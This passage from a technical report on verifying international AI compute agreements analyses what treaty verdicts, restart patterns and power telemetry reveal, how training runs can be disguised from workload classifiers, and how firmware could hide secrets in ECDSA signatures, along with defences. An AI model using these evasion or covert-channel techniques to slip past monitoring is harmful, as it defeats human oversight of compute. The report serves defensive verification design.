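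Signing keys are harder to protect because every signature uses a new $k$. If a permitted release time fell between the fast signatures and the slow ones, an attacker could still tell them apart after rounding. The safe choice for ECDSA is a single release time later than the slowest signature. *Vulnerability bounds and leakage resilience of blinded cryptography under timing attacks* (Köpf and Smith, 2010) proves that a public-key encryption system that is secure without timing information stays secure when the attacker has that information, if the device uses both blinding and bucketing.

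For all of this to work, the designers must know how long the slowest check can take. Moghimi and colleagues considered adding a fixed delay to TPM commands as a stopgap, but noted that the right delay is not easy to find because chips differ in speed. Intel's TPM took about 130 milliseconds to sign, and the STMicroelectronics chip was several times faster. A treaty system would also have to allow for growth in the prover's cluster. If the prover expanded to 20,000 accelerators, hashing the full log would take 560 milliseconds, and the verifier would learn of the expansion from the first reply to miss the 459-millisecond limit.

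## What can be inferred from many chips together?

A large training job spreads one model over thousands of chips, which exchange results after every batch of data. These chips therefore start, pause and restart together, at times unrelated to the activity of chips on other jobs. A verifier that compares messages from a whole fleet can work out which chips share a job, how long the job lasts and roughly how much computation it uses.

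These coincidences appear only when messages depend on the job, for example when a chip requests permission to start, reports a restart counter or misses a heartbeat. Verdicts sent on a fixed schedule with no other data do not show them.

### Chips that restart together

In most large training systems, one fault stops every chip. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that when an accelerator or server fails at Meta, all the chips return to the last saved copy of the model, rebuild their connections and resume. In the version of flexHEG where each secure element asks permission before linking to other chips, every restart of the job in the running example would trigger 16,384 requests within a few minutes.

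The verifier could quickly use these bursts to sort the chips into groups. Suppose a site runs several jobs, each of which restarts eight times a day at random moments. The chance that a given restart of one job falls in the same minute as a restart of another is about 1 in 180, and the chance of five such matches in a row is about 1 in 190 billion. The fleet contains only 134 million pairs of chips, so within a day the verifier could be nearly certain which chips were running the same job.

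The size of a group is also a clue to what its chips are doing. A chatbot service usually runs many separate copies of a model on a few chips each, and a fault interrupts only one copy. If thousands of chips restart at once, they are probably training.

Data-centre operators already sort chips in a similar way. *LLMPrism* (2025) describes a tool that sorted 2,880 accelerators into 19 training jobs using one minute of network traffic, and the cluster's users confirmed the result. The tool recorded which machines were exchanging data, so a verifier with only restart times would need to watch for longer.

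Chips that go silent together are not necessarily working on the same job. A power cut or network fault can silence a whole building whatever its chips are doing, though a network fault does not raise the restart counters. With newer training methods, chips on the same job may also not all restart together. Salpekar and colleagues divide the chips into replicas of several thousand, each with its own copy of the model, and restart only the replica that contains the fault. In a test with 98,000 accelerators, this cut the pause in training from 10 minutes to 3. A verifier watching restarts might mistake such a job for several smaller ones.

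### From a group of chips to a compute estimate

Once the verifier knows how many chips share a job and for how long, it can estimate the computation as

$$C = N \times t \times p \times u,$$

where $N$ is the number of chips, $t$ is the training time in seconds, $p$ is a chip's peak speed and $u$ is utilisation, the share of that peak that goes into useful work. An H100 peaks at $9.89 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. The speed assumed in the running example is about 40% of that, which gives $5.0 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP for the 90-day run.

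Utilisation is the hardest of these to know. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites 55.2% for a ByteDance system on 12,288 accelerators. If the verifier knows only that utilisation lies between 30% and 55%, its estimate ranges from $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ to $6.9 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP.

Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. With errors of 10% in the number of chips, 3% in the time and 30% in utilisation, the combined error is about 32%. Halving the error in the chip count would only reduce it to 31%. A spy would therefore gain more from a better estimate of the prover's utilisation than from a more accurate chip count.

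A verifier that did not know the arithmetic format could also misjudge the amount of computation by up to a factor of two. An A100, an older accelerator, can do twice as many operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, according to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026).

It must also subtract the time lost to failures. Salpekar and colleagues lost 3% to 5% of training time with about 32,000 accelerators, but they estimate that the usual method would lose 56% with 100,000. The restart pattern also helps estimate this loss, because it shows how often the job stopped and for how long.

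### Estimating a job's size from its failures

A verifier that receives messages from only a few chips can still estimate the size of their job, because each chip restarts whenever any other chip in the job fails, and larger jobs fail more often.

Meta's training of the language model Llama 3 provides a rate. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s. That is one interruption for every

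$$\frac{16{,}384 \times 54 \times 24}{419} \approx 50{,}700$$

accelerator-hours. If a chip under treaty restarted 20 times a day at this rate, its job would involve about $20 \times 50{,}700 / 24$, or 42,000 chips.

Other published rates lead to different results. Salpekar and colleagues recorded 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a job on about 32,000 accelerators, and give a rate of one failure every 18 minutes for 100,000 accelerators. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate of one every 30 minutes for a cluster of that size. The table assumes eight accelerators per server.

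| Source of the rate | Accelerator-hours per interruption | Job size implied by 20 restarts a day |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 50,700 | 42,000 chips |
| Salpekar and colleagues, 32,000 accelerators | 83,500 | 70,000 chips |
| Salpekar and colleagues, 100,000 accelerators | 30,000 | 25,000 chips |
| *From Detection to Recovery*, 100,000 accelerators | 50,000 | 42,000 chips |

The two figures from Salpekar and colleagues are the most worrying for a would-be spy because they come from the same company. If failures rose in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would have a failure about every 50 minutes, not every 18. For a 90-day run at the speed assumed in the running example, the range from 25,000 to 70,000 chips corresponds to $8 \times 10^{25}$ to $2.2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP.

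Failure rates also depend on upkeep. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a cluster of thousands of accelerators whose operators cut the daily hardware failure rate from 2% to 0.1%. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) cites a cluster of 16,000 A100s whose failure rate varied sevenfold over time. Faulty accelerator computation, once the leading cause of interruptions at Meta, has fallen to fourth place since engineers began isolating malfunctioning chips more aggressively.

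Different reports may also count different events. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* gives 38,236 explicit failures in three months for a ByteDance system on 9,600 accelerators. If each failure had stopped the whole job, the job would have restarted every three or four minutes, which is hard to reconcile with the 97% effective training time reported for the same system.

Watching for longer reduces only the random part of the error. The statistical uncertainty is about 22% after 20 restarts in one day and about 4% after 600 in a month, but the verifier still does not know the prover's true failure rate. Comparing the prover's current job with an earlier one works better. If a job of known size restarted ten times a day and its successor restarts 20 times a day, the new job is probably larger, though less reliable hardware could have the same effect.

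The length of each pause is another clue to how many chips are running together. Salpekar and colleagues found that setting up connections between chips took 17 seconds with 16,000 accelerators and about 200 seconds with 98,000. A verifier could compare the prover's pauses with those of its own clusters, allowing for differences in software.

### What power and telemetry data reveal

Several experiments designed to detect cheating also show what a spying verifier could learn from power use and built-in counters. The verifier would get this data only from equipment inside the data centre, or if the data were shared under the treaty for another purpose, such as explaining missed heartbeats.

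In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe to the power cable of one H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces of 17 open language models and 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. Training stood out mainly because the chip draws noticeably less power while it updates the model's weights, since memory speed limits that step.

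They also tried to disguise training as inference. The classifier caught three kinds of disguise at least 99% of the time, even when it had no examples of the kind being tested. It caught the fourth, which updated only a small set of added weights and mixed this with inference, between 48% and 88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the dip in power raised this to at least 98%.

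Slower measurements can also reveal training. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine built-in counters once a second, covering measures such as power, temperature and memory use. From 1,404 runs on nine kinds of accelerator, they built a classifier that recognised training with 98.2% accuracy. Its detection rate fell to between 43% and 87% for unfamiliar disguises designed with inside knowledge of an earlier version. Training on several accelerators was the easiest to detect, at 99.6% or more, partly because the traffic between chips is hard to disguise, but the largest systems they tested had only eight accelerators.

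Kimpson, whose single-chip experiment is described earlier, also hid bursts of training among ordinary inference. The detector found all 188 bursts that counted towards the result, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

These results make some earlier doubts out of date. In 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicted that classifying work by its power consumption would be difficult. Harack and colleagues wrote a year later that even fine-grained power data could not reliably identify a workload.

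Harack and colleagues also distinguish between fine-grained and aggregate power data. Someone who samples a single accelerator's power 1,000 times a second can, under certain conditions, extract data from the chip, even with confidential computing switched on. Harack and colleagues consider this infeasible with aggregate data, but aggregate data can give an accurate estimate of how much computation took place and may help to identify the kind of work. A site-wide power meter might therefore reveal the size of a training run without exposing the model's contents.

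Estimates of computation from power use are accurate only if the prover is not trying to mislead. The prover controls the number format, the voltage and the numbers being multiplied, all of which affect the energy used per operation. Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much hidden computation on A100s a perfect power meter would fail to rule out. The worst case was 116% of the machine's maximum computation in its declared format, because hidden work might use a faster format. The figure fell to 5.9% under the tightest restrictions, which included letting the verifier rerun the declared work.

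A meter for the whole building benefits instead from chips in a training job raising and lowering their power together. The swings in the total power of $M$ chips are $M$ times as large as one chip's if the chips move in step, but only $\sqrt{M}$ times as large if they work independently. With 16,384 chips, the synchronised swing is 128 times as large as the independent one.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated such a meter and looked for a rhythm of roughly one training step per second. They detected at least 96% of undisguised runs in five-minute recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter needed only two readings a second. The most effective disguise, which varied the amount of work in each step, hid training in up to 73% of recordings, but monitoring over a full day caught at least 87% of disguised runs.

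No one has confirmed this at a real multi-chip facility, and the simulated rhythm may be too fast to represent the largest jobs. Salpekar and colleagues report that a normal step takes about 20 seconds. A verifier could search for slower rhythms but would have to analyse longer stretches of data. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) provides public power measurements of H100s and a method for scaling them up to a whole facility, which could be a starting point for more realistic tests.

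An honest prover that wanted privacy could use the same disguises as cheats, but they would make training much less efficient. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed training by 28% to 69%. In small-scale tests by Kimpson and colleagues, varying the work per step enough to defeat the building meter required 93% to 267% more computation to train an equally good model.

### Why random noise on each chip averages out

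It might seem simpler to have each chip delay its messages by a random amount. But the verifier can average over many chips, just as it can over many replies from one. If each message has a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $N$ independent messages has an error of only

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

Suppose all 16,384 chips start a job at 09:00 and each waits a random time of up to an hour before reporting. From one report, the verifier can estimate the start time to within about 17 minutes. If it averages the times of all the reports and subtracts the expected half-hour delay, it can estimate the start to within about eight seconds. The first report is even more useful, because with so many chips, at least one will typically report within a second of 09:00.

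Random silences fail for the same reason. If every chip randomly skips 5% of its heartbeats, about 819 of the 16,384 are missing at any time, give or take 28. When a job on 1,000 chips stops and their heartbeats stop with it, the number missing rises by about 950. Differential privacy has the same problem if its guarantee covers only one chip at a time, because a training job changes the messages of thousands of chips.

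A random delay shared by all the chips can hide the start time, because averaging across the chips does not remove it. But if each job has its own delay, the chips running that job still report together, so the verifier can tell which chips share a job. To hide these groups as well, every chip at the site has to report on the same timetable, whatever job it is running.

### What satellite images and purchases add

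Outside information can supply the numbers that a verdict stream leaves out. Parshall (2026) estimates in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* that an H100 and its share of the server use about one kilowatt, and that cooling adds 30% to 110%. Facilities that draw more than about 10 megawatts are easy to detect by satellite, and the data centre in the running example would draw about 26 megawatts.

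If the verifier estimated that figure from the site's cooling equipment and electrical substation, it could infer that the site held between 12,000 and 20,000 H100s. It would still need to know the kind of chip, because some newer liquid-cooled servers need about half as much power for the same computing speed, by Parshall's calculation. Purchase records or a treaty's chip registry could identify the chip.

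Images and purchases show what a site could do, and the message pattern shows when its chips worked and which ones worked together. Each can also correct the other. If the restart rate suggested a job on 42,000 chips but the site had power for only 20,000, either the job also ran at another site or the assumed failure rate was wrong. Once the verifier knew the true number of chips, it could calculate the prover's own failure rate and use it to estimate the size of later jobs.

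### Reporting on a whole site at once

The most direct remedy is to send one verdict for the whole site. The secure elements would compare their records inside the data centre, so the verifier would never see which chips restarted together. The verdict could leave through the gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose, because it already re-times outgoing hashes. They expect a large installation to spread parts of the gateway's work over many smaller devices, perhaps one for each group of chips, so the site would have to merge the outputs of those devices before anything left.

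Merging the streams only partway helps much less. Harack and colleagues suggest treating "pods" of dozens to hundreds of chips as units for verification. With 72 chips to a pod, the running example would produce 228 streams instead of 16,384. The pods in a training job would still restart together, so the verifier could measure the job's size to the nearest pod.

A site verdict has to allow for broken chips. At Llama 3's failure rate, the site would have about eight interruptions a day, so it would often fail a rule that every chip must report. Publishing the exact number of missing chips would reveal the site's failure history. The verdict could instead mean that at least 98% of chips reported and that all of those that reported complied. A cheat could then remove up to 327 chips from supervision, and in a year those chips could perform about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, or 4% of the treaty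 limit. A further rule, also checked inside the site, could forbid any chip from being absent for more than a few days.

A site verdict also removes a useful cross-check for the verifier. If a compromised secure element reported that its chip was idle, but the chip restarted in step with thousands of others, the mismatch would show that the report was false. A site verdict hides that pattern, so the verifier has to rely more heavily on the secure elements.

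Secure aggregation is a cryptographic way to add up reports without showing the individual values to whoever computes the total. Each pair of chips shares a secret random number, which one chip adds to its report and the other subtracts from its own. Suppose chips A, B and C each have a 1 to report, meaning "compliant". A and B share the number 57, A and C share 20, and B and C share 31. A sends $1 + 57 + 20 = 78$, B sends $1 - 57 + 31 = -25$, and C sends $1 - 20 - 31 = -50$. The total is 3, but none of the three messages reveals its chip's value.

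If every honest chip reports "compliant" anyway, hiding individual verdicts doesn't protect the sensitive information, which is in the missing reports. Secure aggregation handles missing reports badly. If C fails, its random numbers no longer cancel, and A and B have to disclose the ones they shared with it, which reveals that C is missing. Someone who sees the messages arrive separately can still time them. The technique is better suited to adding up private quantities such as FLOP counts, with the sum taken inside the site.

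A more direct way to prevent the absences is to keep chips reporting during outages. When one server fails, the rest of a training job stops, but most of its servers still have power. If heartbeats come from secure elements that do not depend on the training software, only the eight chips in the broken server stop reporting, while the other 16,376 continue. The verifier can then detect the hardware fault but can't infer the size of the job from it. This works only if the chips do not also send job-start requests or restart counts.

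A battery could also keep the secure element and its network link running through a short power cut. This would help the verifier too, because the tamper sensors would stay on when somebody might try to open the hardware. A long power cut would still drain the batteries and stop all heartbeats from the site. The prover could not fill that gap with substitute heartbeats, because any relay able to sign them could also sign for a chip that somebody had opened.

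## Could verifier-supplied firmware send secrets out with the verdicts?

A verifier has little reason to trust a secure element that the prover programmed, so it may insist on supplying the firmware. The prover would then have a rival's software running beside its accelerators. That software could read records the verifier is not supposed to see, and it would write the messages that leave the building. American arms-control planners faced the same problem in 1978, when they wanted to let the Soviet Union count missiles without learning where they were.

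### The missile plan of 1978

The plan concerned Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos, as recounted in *The history of subliminal channels* (1998) by Gustavus Simmons, who was a cryptographer at the American nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia. According to the textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control*, giant trucks would move 100 missiles at random among the silos, and observers would not be able to tell whether a truck was loaded. A Soviet first strike would then have to hit all 1,000 silos to succeed.

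The Soviets would want proof that there were no more than 100 missiles. Each silo would hold a Soviet sensor package that detected whether a missile was there, signed the one-bit answer and sent it to Moscow through an American monitoring station. The Soviets needed signatures they could check and the Americans could not forge. The Americans also had to be sure that only the one bit got out, because ten more bits could identify a silo ($2^{10} = 1{,}024$).

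Simmons discovered that the signatures could carry those extra bits. According to a 2018 post on ScienceBlogs, all the experts had approved the scheme by the time Sandia saw it, and Sandia's job was only to help with the hardware. The National Security Agency, which had helped develop the scheme, accepted that the trick worked in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent in practice. The United States never used the scheme, which Simmons put down to its cost. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, a later missile treaty took a simpler approach in which one side could name 20 silos and the other would uncap them for satellites to look inside.

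Some of the history is uncertain, because Simmons wrote it down about 20 years later. A ScienceBlogs post links the plan to SALT II, a 1979 arms agreement, but one reader objected that SALT II did not require cuts in Minuteman missiles. The post suggests that Simmons may have confused the Minuteman with another missile, the MX Peacekeeper. This uncertainty does not affect the cryptography, which Simmons published in detail.

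### A hidden bit that the warden cannot see

*The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel* (Simmons, 1984) named these hidden routes subliminal channels. In it, two prisoners exchange messages through a warden who reads everything. The American monitoring station had the warden's role in the missile plan.

A follow-up paper, *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985), gives a one-bit example. The sender claims to have one secret encryption key and gives the warden the matching decryption key. In fact the sender has two, and a message encrypted with either decrypts to the same text. The warden decrypts each message, finds what he expected and passes it on. The receiver knows both encryption keys, so he can work out which one the sender used and read the first as 0 and the second as 1.

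In this early version, every hidden bit weakened the protection against forgery. Suppose a message includes 16 bits that prove it is genuine, so that a random forgery has a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. Hiding four bits leaves 12 for authentication, and the chance rises to 1 in 4,096. Digital signatures removed this tradeoff. Simmons showed that some signatures contain as many spare bits as the message has bits, and that detecting a message hidden in them can be as hard as breaking the signature scheme. By 1998, the number of bits that could be hidden in one signature had grown from a couple to potentially a couple of hundred.

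### The random number in a chip's signature

A chip's verdict is one bit, but a typical ECDSA signature on it has 512 bits. Those bits make up two numbers, $r$ and $s$, which depend on a secret number $k$ that the firmware picks for each signature. Verifying the signature does not show how the firmware chose $k$.

The simplest way to hide a message is to keep trying values of $k$ until part of $r$ matches the message. *Nuclear Command and Control* gives the example of two accomplices who agree to use bits 72 to 81. Hiding ten bits takes about 1,000 tries on average, and each further bit doubles that number. At 1,000 tries a second, ten bits would take about a second and 30 bits about 12 days.

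A verifier that knows the chip's private key $d$ can receive much more. It might know the key because its firmware generated the key in a predictable way. The verifier can then rearrange the signing equation given earlier to find $k$:

$$k = s^{-1}(H(m) + d\,r) \bmod n.$$

The firmware could encrypt a message of nearly 256 bits and use the result as $k$. The verifier would recover $k$ from the equation and decrypt it, while everyone else would see an ordinary signature. Simmons described this method in 1985 for ElGamal's signature scheme, a forerunner of ECDSA.

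Hidden bits would also get around the limits on questioning discussed earlier. A verifier that can change the threshold needs ten yes-or-no answers to estimate the size of a training run to within 1%. Firmware that can read the log of operations could hide the same ten bits in a single "compliant" verdict, even if the verdict is sent on schedule and the rule never changes.

### Kleptography and Dark Skippy

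In the 1990s the cryptographers Adam Young and Moti Yung studied devices that use their own cryptography to leak their keys, and named the subject kleptography. In their attacks, the device encrypts the stolen key with the attacker's public key before hiding it in normal-looking output. An engineer who took the device apart could find the attacker's public key but could not read what the device had leaked.

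Such an attack can need very little output. Bitcoin Optech (2024), a technical newsletter, reported on Dark Skippy, an attack on the small devices people use to sign Bitcoin transactions. Lloyd Fournier, Nick Farrow and Robin Linus found that corrupted firmware could leak the master secret behind all of a user's funds in two signatures, while the best earlier attack they knew of needed dozens. Both signatures can belong to one transaction, so a user could be exposed the first time they spent any money. The researchers warned roughly 15 manufacturers before announcing the attack.

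Like a secure element, these devices often have no internet connection of their own. Optech notes that the attack works even if the device exchanges data only through memory cards or printed codes, because the signatures carry the secret out. Dark Skippy was a demonstration by researchers. According to notes to a discussion on Stephan Livera's podcast, it requires a high level of expertise and nobody has seen it used in a real attack.

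With a chip's signing key, a spying verifier could read a long hidden message in every later signature. It could also forge a "non-compliant" verdict to accuse an honest prover.

### Signatures that leave nothing to choose

The most direct defence is a signature scheme in which each message has only one valid signature. *Nuclear Command and Control* recommends RSA for this reason. The prover's computer would check each signature with the public key before letting it out. If the signature passed, it would be the only valid one for that message, so the firmware could not have hidden anything in the choice of signature. The designers would have to avoid versions of RSA that add a random number to the signature, because the firmware could hide secrets in that number. They would also have to leave the firmware no choice over any other field in the message, because it could hide secrets in a counter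 value or timestamp just as well as in $k$.

ECDSA also has a deterministic version, in which the firmware calculates $k$ from the message and the private key. The podcast notes list it as a defence against Dark Skippy. But only someone with the private key can check that the firmware calculated $k$ this way, and a prover with the key could forge its own verdicts. The deterministic version therefore protects against a poor source of random numbers in honest firmware, but not against malicious firmware.

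Another approach lets both sides contribute to $k$. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. The firmware picks a secret number $k_0$ and sends the prover's computer the point $k_0G$, where $G$ is a public point on the mathematical curve that ECDSA uses. Nobody can feasibly work out $k_0$ from this point.
2. The prover's computer replies with a random number $t$.
3. The firmware signs with $k = k_0 + t$.
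4. The prover's computer adds $tG$ to the point it received and checks that the result matches $r$.

The firmware had to settle on $k_0$ before it received $t$, so it cannot control the sum. The prover's computer cannot determine $k$, so it cannot forge signatures. Practical versions include further steps to protect the signing key. Optech knew of two Bitcoin signing devices that used a protocol of this kind in 2024. The protocol adds an exchange of messages to each signature, which would hardly matter for a daily verdict.

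Cankaya and colleagues use a similar coin-flip protocol for the random numbers in network traffic. For example, an internet connection starts counting its data from an unpredictable number, because an outsider who guessed it might hijack the connection. In their gateway, a device from each side commits to a number, then both reveal their numbers and the gateway combines them bit by bit. If one device contributes 1011 and the other 0110, the result is 1101, with a 1 wherever the two differ. Neither side can control the result if the other's number is random.

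Malicious firmware could still leak bits by abandoning some signatures. It can work out the final $k$ before it signs, pretend to crash if the value does not suit the leak, and try again with a new $t$. Choosing among $2^b$ attempts lets it hide $b$ bits in the signature. *Non interactive anti-exfil (airgap compatible)* (2024), a forum discussion among Bitcoin developers, makes the same calculation for a device that can try many values unobserved. At four bits per signature, 32 signatures would leak a 128-bit secret. One participant suggests a time limit long enough for nearly all honest signatures but too short for a search. Another concedes that these protocols can't fully protect against malicious hardware, which might leak by radio or some other side channel.

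### Reverse firewalls

A cryptographic reverse firewall, which Ilya Mironov and Noah Stephens-Davidowitz introduced in 2015, protects a computer's owner from a computer that hides secrets in its messages. It sits on the outgoing line and mixes fresh random numbers into each message, which scrambles any hidden content but leaves the message working. It can do this without knowing the computer's secret keys. The prover could own the firewall, since a faulty one could block verdicts but not forge them.

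A reverse firewall works well only with cryptography that lets a third party refresh the random numbers. ECDSA barely allows this. Anyone can replace $s$ with $n - s$ and the signature will still be valid, so a firewall that always passes on the smaller of the two removes one bit of free choice. But the firewall can't change $k$ without the private key. Designers who want to use one would therefore need a different signature scheme or one of the joint protocols for choosing $k$.

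### What open firmware can and cannot show

The flexHEG design is open source, so the prover could read the verifier's firmware before accepting it, but the verifier might install something else. Reproducible builds address this by having both sides build the program from the same source code with the same tools and check that the two files match bit for bit. The secure element would then have to show that it was running that file.

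An example from nuclear arms control shows what this kind of check can miss. In *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024), Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues attacked their own radiation detector. They secretly replaced functions in a standard software library but left the main program that used it unchanged, so a check on the main program's source code would have found nothing wrong. In one scenario, the altered library counts 10% of the gamma rays twice, so that a warhead with 10% of its gamma-emitting material removed looks complete.

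Vavrek and colleagues' remedy is to test the whole system at once. An inspector feeds an untampered detector a secret series of random settings and records the outputs. After the other side has had the equipment, the inspector repeats the series and looks for differences larger than the normal statistical noise. The method detected both kinds of tampering they tried.

Testing a secure element's behavior would help a verifier more than a prover. A verifier could record how its secure element behaved before shipping it and later check whether the prover had altered it. A prover looking for a function the verifier had built in from the start would have no clean device to compare with. Random tests would also be unlikely to trigger the function. If the firmware leaked information only after receiving one particular 64-bit number as its proof-of-freshness challenge, each random test would have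 about one chance in $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ of triggering the leak, while the verifier could send the number at any time.

For the hardware, *Nuclear Command and Control* describes a "cut and choose" method from research on monitoring nuclear tests. One side builds several devices, and the other picks some to dismantle. If a verifier supplied 20,000 secure elements and the prover dismantled 2,000 at random, the prover would almost certainly find a hidden function that was present in 100 of the 20,000. If only one device had it, the chance of finding it would be 10%. One compromised device might be enough for a spy, because in the flexHEG scheme the log of operations travels with the data between chips, so a single device could learn the total for the whole job.

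Dismantling a chip may not reveal the hidden function anyway. Cankaya cites a demonstration in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing only the impurities that give silicon its electrical properties. This added no circuits and left the layout unchanged, so even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to show the difference. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and others, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

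### Making rival computers agree

Cankaya proposes letting each side use a computer it trusts and releasing only results on which the computers agree. The principle goes back to the missile era. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* describes a system from Sandia that links two or more authentication channels, so that each party has to trust only the part it contributed. Cankaya's version must also keep model weights and customers' conversations secret, whereas none of the data in the Sandia system had to be kept secret from anyone.

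When the verifier wants to check part of the prover's records, the process runs as follows:

1. The verifier sends its request into a sealed room in the prover's data centre. The link carries light in only one direction, and the prover can watch for signals going the other way.
2. The prover supplies the matching data to at least three small groups of computers. The prover trusts one group, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. They use different hardware and software, and they have no other connection to the outside.
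3. Each group repeats the prover's computation and decides whether it followed the rules.
4. The groups compare their verdicts. If they disagree, nothing leaves the room and an investigation begins.
5. An agreed verdict goes through a gateway that the prover controls, which turns the light signal into an electrical one and then sends out a new light signal. This removes anything hidden in the colour or phase of the original light. The gateway also decides when to send, which removes deliberate delays.

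Each side could suspect the other's equipment of altering or adding to the message, so Cankaya uses optical splitters. In the simplest kind, two glass fibres are fused so that light from one also enters the other. One splitter gives the prover a copy of what the verifier's computer sends. Another returns a copy of the gateway's output to the verifier's computer, which can check that the gateway changed nothing. A splitter contains no electronics, and both sides can examine it under a microscope.

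The comparison covers only what the prover can calculate for itself. Elsewhere in the design, the verifier's equipment sends signed hashes of the data centre's traffic. The prover can recalculate the hashes but not the signatures, which are made with the verifier's private key. If the signature contained a free choice of $k$, a hidden message could pass through the splitters and the gateway unnoticed, just as it could have passed through the American monitoring station. A scheme with one valid signature per message would prevent this. Cankaya does handle a similar problem with timestamps. The verifier's equipment sends none, because nobody could check their last few digits, and each side records the arrival times itself.

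Honest computers also have to get exactly the same result. Different processors may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently, which would cause false disagreements. Cankaya argues that different processors can reproduce a computation exactly if the prover records details such as the software versions and the number of requests processed together.

### How many faults to allow

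The verifier's computer could still be programmed to send a message through deliberate disagreements, so Cankaya wants an agreed limit on faults. He counts one bit per fault, but a fault can convey more if the computer can control its timing. Suppose the room produces one verdict a day and the treaty allows three faults a year. There are about 8.1 million ways to place up to three faults among 365 days, so the pattern can carry about 23 bits, enough for the start date of a training run and the number of chips involved. If the verdicts came out in monthly batches and a fault held back the whole batch, there would be only 299 patterns, or about 8 bits. The limit therefore needs to cover the timing of faults as well as their number.

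The budget also has to allow for genuine breakdowns. Cankaya thinks the room might need only three racks. If each rack held 72 accelerators that failed as often as those that trained Llama 3, an interruption would occur about every ten days, far more than three a year. The computers could repeat a failed check before the verdict was due, so the verifier would never learn of most breakdowns. A deliberate fault would then have to happen several times in a row to have any effect, which would make it look more suspicious.

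A prover could also abuse the budget by having its own computer disagree whenever the true verdict was "non-compliant". Three tolerated faults might then hide three violations, which is a good reason to investigate every disagreement, even within the budget. The third party's computer would help show which side's computer was wrong. Letting two out of three computers decide would prevent either side from blocking a verdict, but the prover and the third party could then outvote the verifier.

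Cankaya and colleagues suggest another way to disguise failures, in a design meant to stop provers from smuggling out data. The gateway would add fake failures that outsiders could not tell from real ones. Doing the same with verdicts would make a spy's message harder to read, but the verifier would lose some honest verdicts, and a cheating prover could blame its missing verdicts on the fake failures.

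Even with these weaknesses, faults are a much riskier channel for a spy than signatures, because both sides can see that a verdict is missing, while a well-hidden message in $k$ leaves no trace. Cankaya assumes that each state wants to avoid getting caught, so forcing a spy to use visible faults is a deterrent. He still thinks practically no leakage from this room to the verifier is tolerable, because the verifier's computers there work directly on the prover's secrets and even a few bits could matter.

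### Nuclear information barriers

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem when they must confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning its design. The usual proposal is an information barrier, a sealed system that measures the object's radiation, analyses the data and shows only whether the object is valid. Cankaya points to two examples. CIVET runs jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides can inspect, and TRIS uses custom hardware to analyse a compressed radiation spectrum.

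Building a barrier that both sides trust has proved difficult. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues warn in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) that the warhead's owner could tamper with the electronics and the inspector could use them to snoop. According to Cankaya, three decades of work on mutually trusted electronics have produced only extremely minimal chips. Vavrek and colleagues still described authentication as an open problem in 2024.

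A verifier that supplies the firmware could hide a leak in it, but letting the prover check for one gives the prover a chance to tamper. Under New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, inspectors who brought their own equipment had to send it to the host country 30 days ahead. The host could partly take it apart during an eight-hour examination and stored it between inspections. This allowed the host to look for hidden functions, but Vavrek and colleagues call such access a prime opportunity for tampering. The risk was tolerable under New START because the measurements were simple. Inspectors only counted neutrons, mainly to confirm that certain objects were not nuclear. A secure element that monitors AI training would be far more complicated, and a prover that examined it closely enough to rule out a leak would also have a chance to alter it.

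Philippe and colleagues avoided electronics by using small detectors in which neutrons leave visible bubbles. Before the inspection, the owner secretly preloads each detector with enough bubbles that a genuine warhead would bring the total to about 1,200. If a genuine warhead should add 700 bubbles at one position, for example, the owner preloads 500. The inspector then sees about 1,200 at every position, whatever the warhead's design. A fake that adds 900 bubbles at that position would bring the total to 1,400, well outside the normal variation of about 35. To stop the owner from preparing special detectors for a fake, the inspector decides at random which set to use with which object. The experiment used patterns of aluminium and steel cubes in place of warheads.

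The equivalent for computing is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation followed certain rules and reveals nothing else about it. The prover's own computers would produce the proof, so no device or firmware from the verifier would handle the secret data. Cankaya treats this as a second plan for when the technique matures, because it is still very slow. In one demonstration he cites, proving a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters took 803 seconds on an A100 accelerator, which could do the computation itself in under a second.

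## How many bits can a stream of verdicts leak?

If one verdict in 1,000 fails, the daily verdicts from the data centre in the running example can leak at most about 187 bits a day. Their arrival times could leak up to about 269,000 bits. A single verdict for the whole site, sent at a fixed time, could leak at most one bit. These figures are upper limits that count every change the verifier could see, and a site with honest hardware would normally leak much less.

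### Counting what could vary

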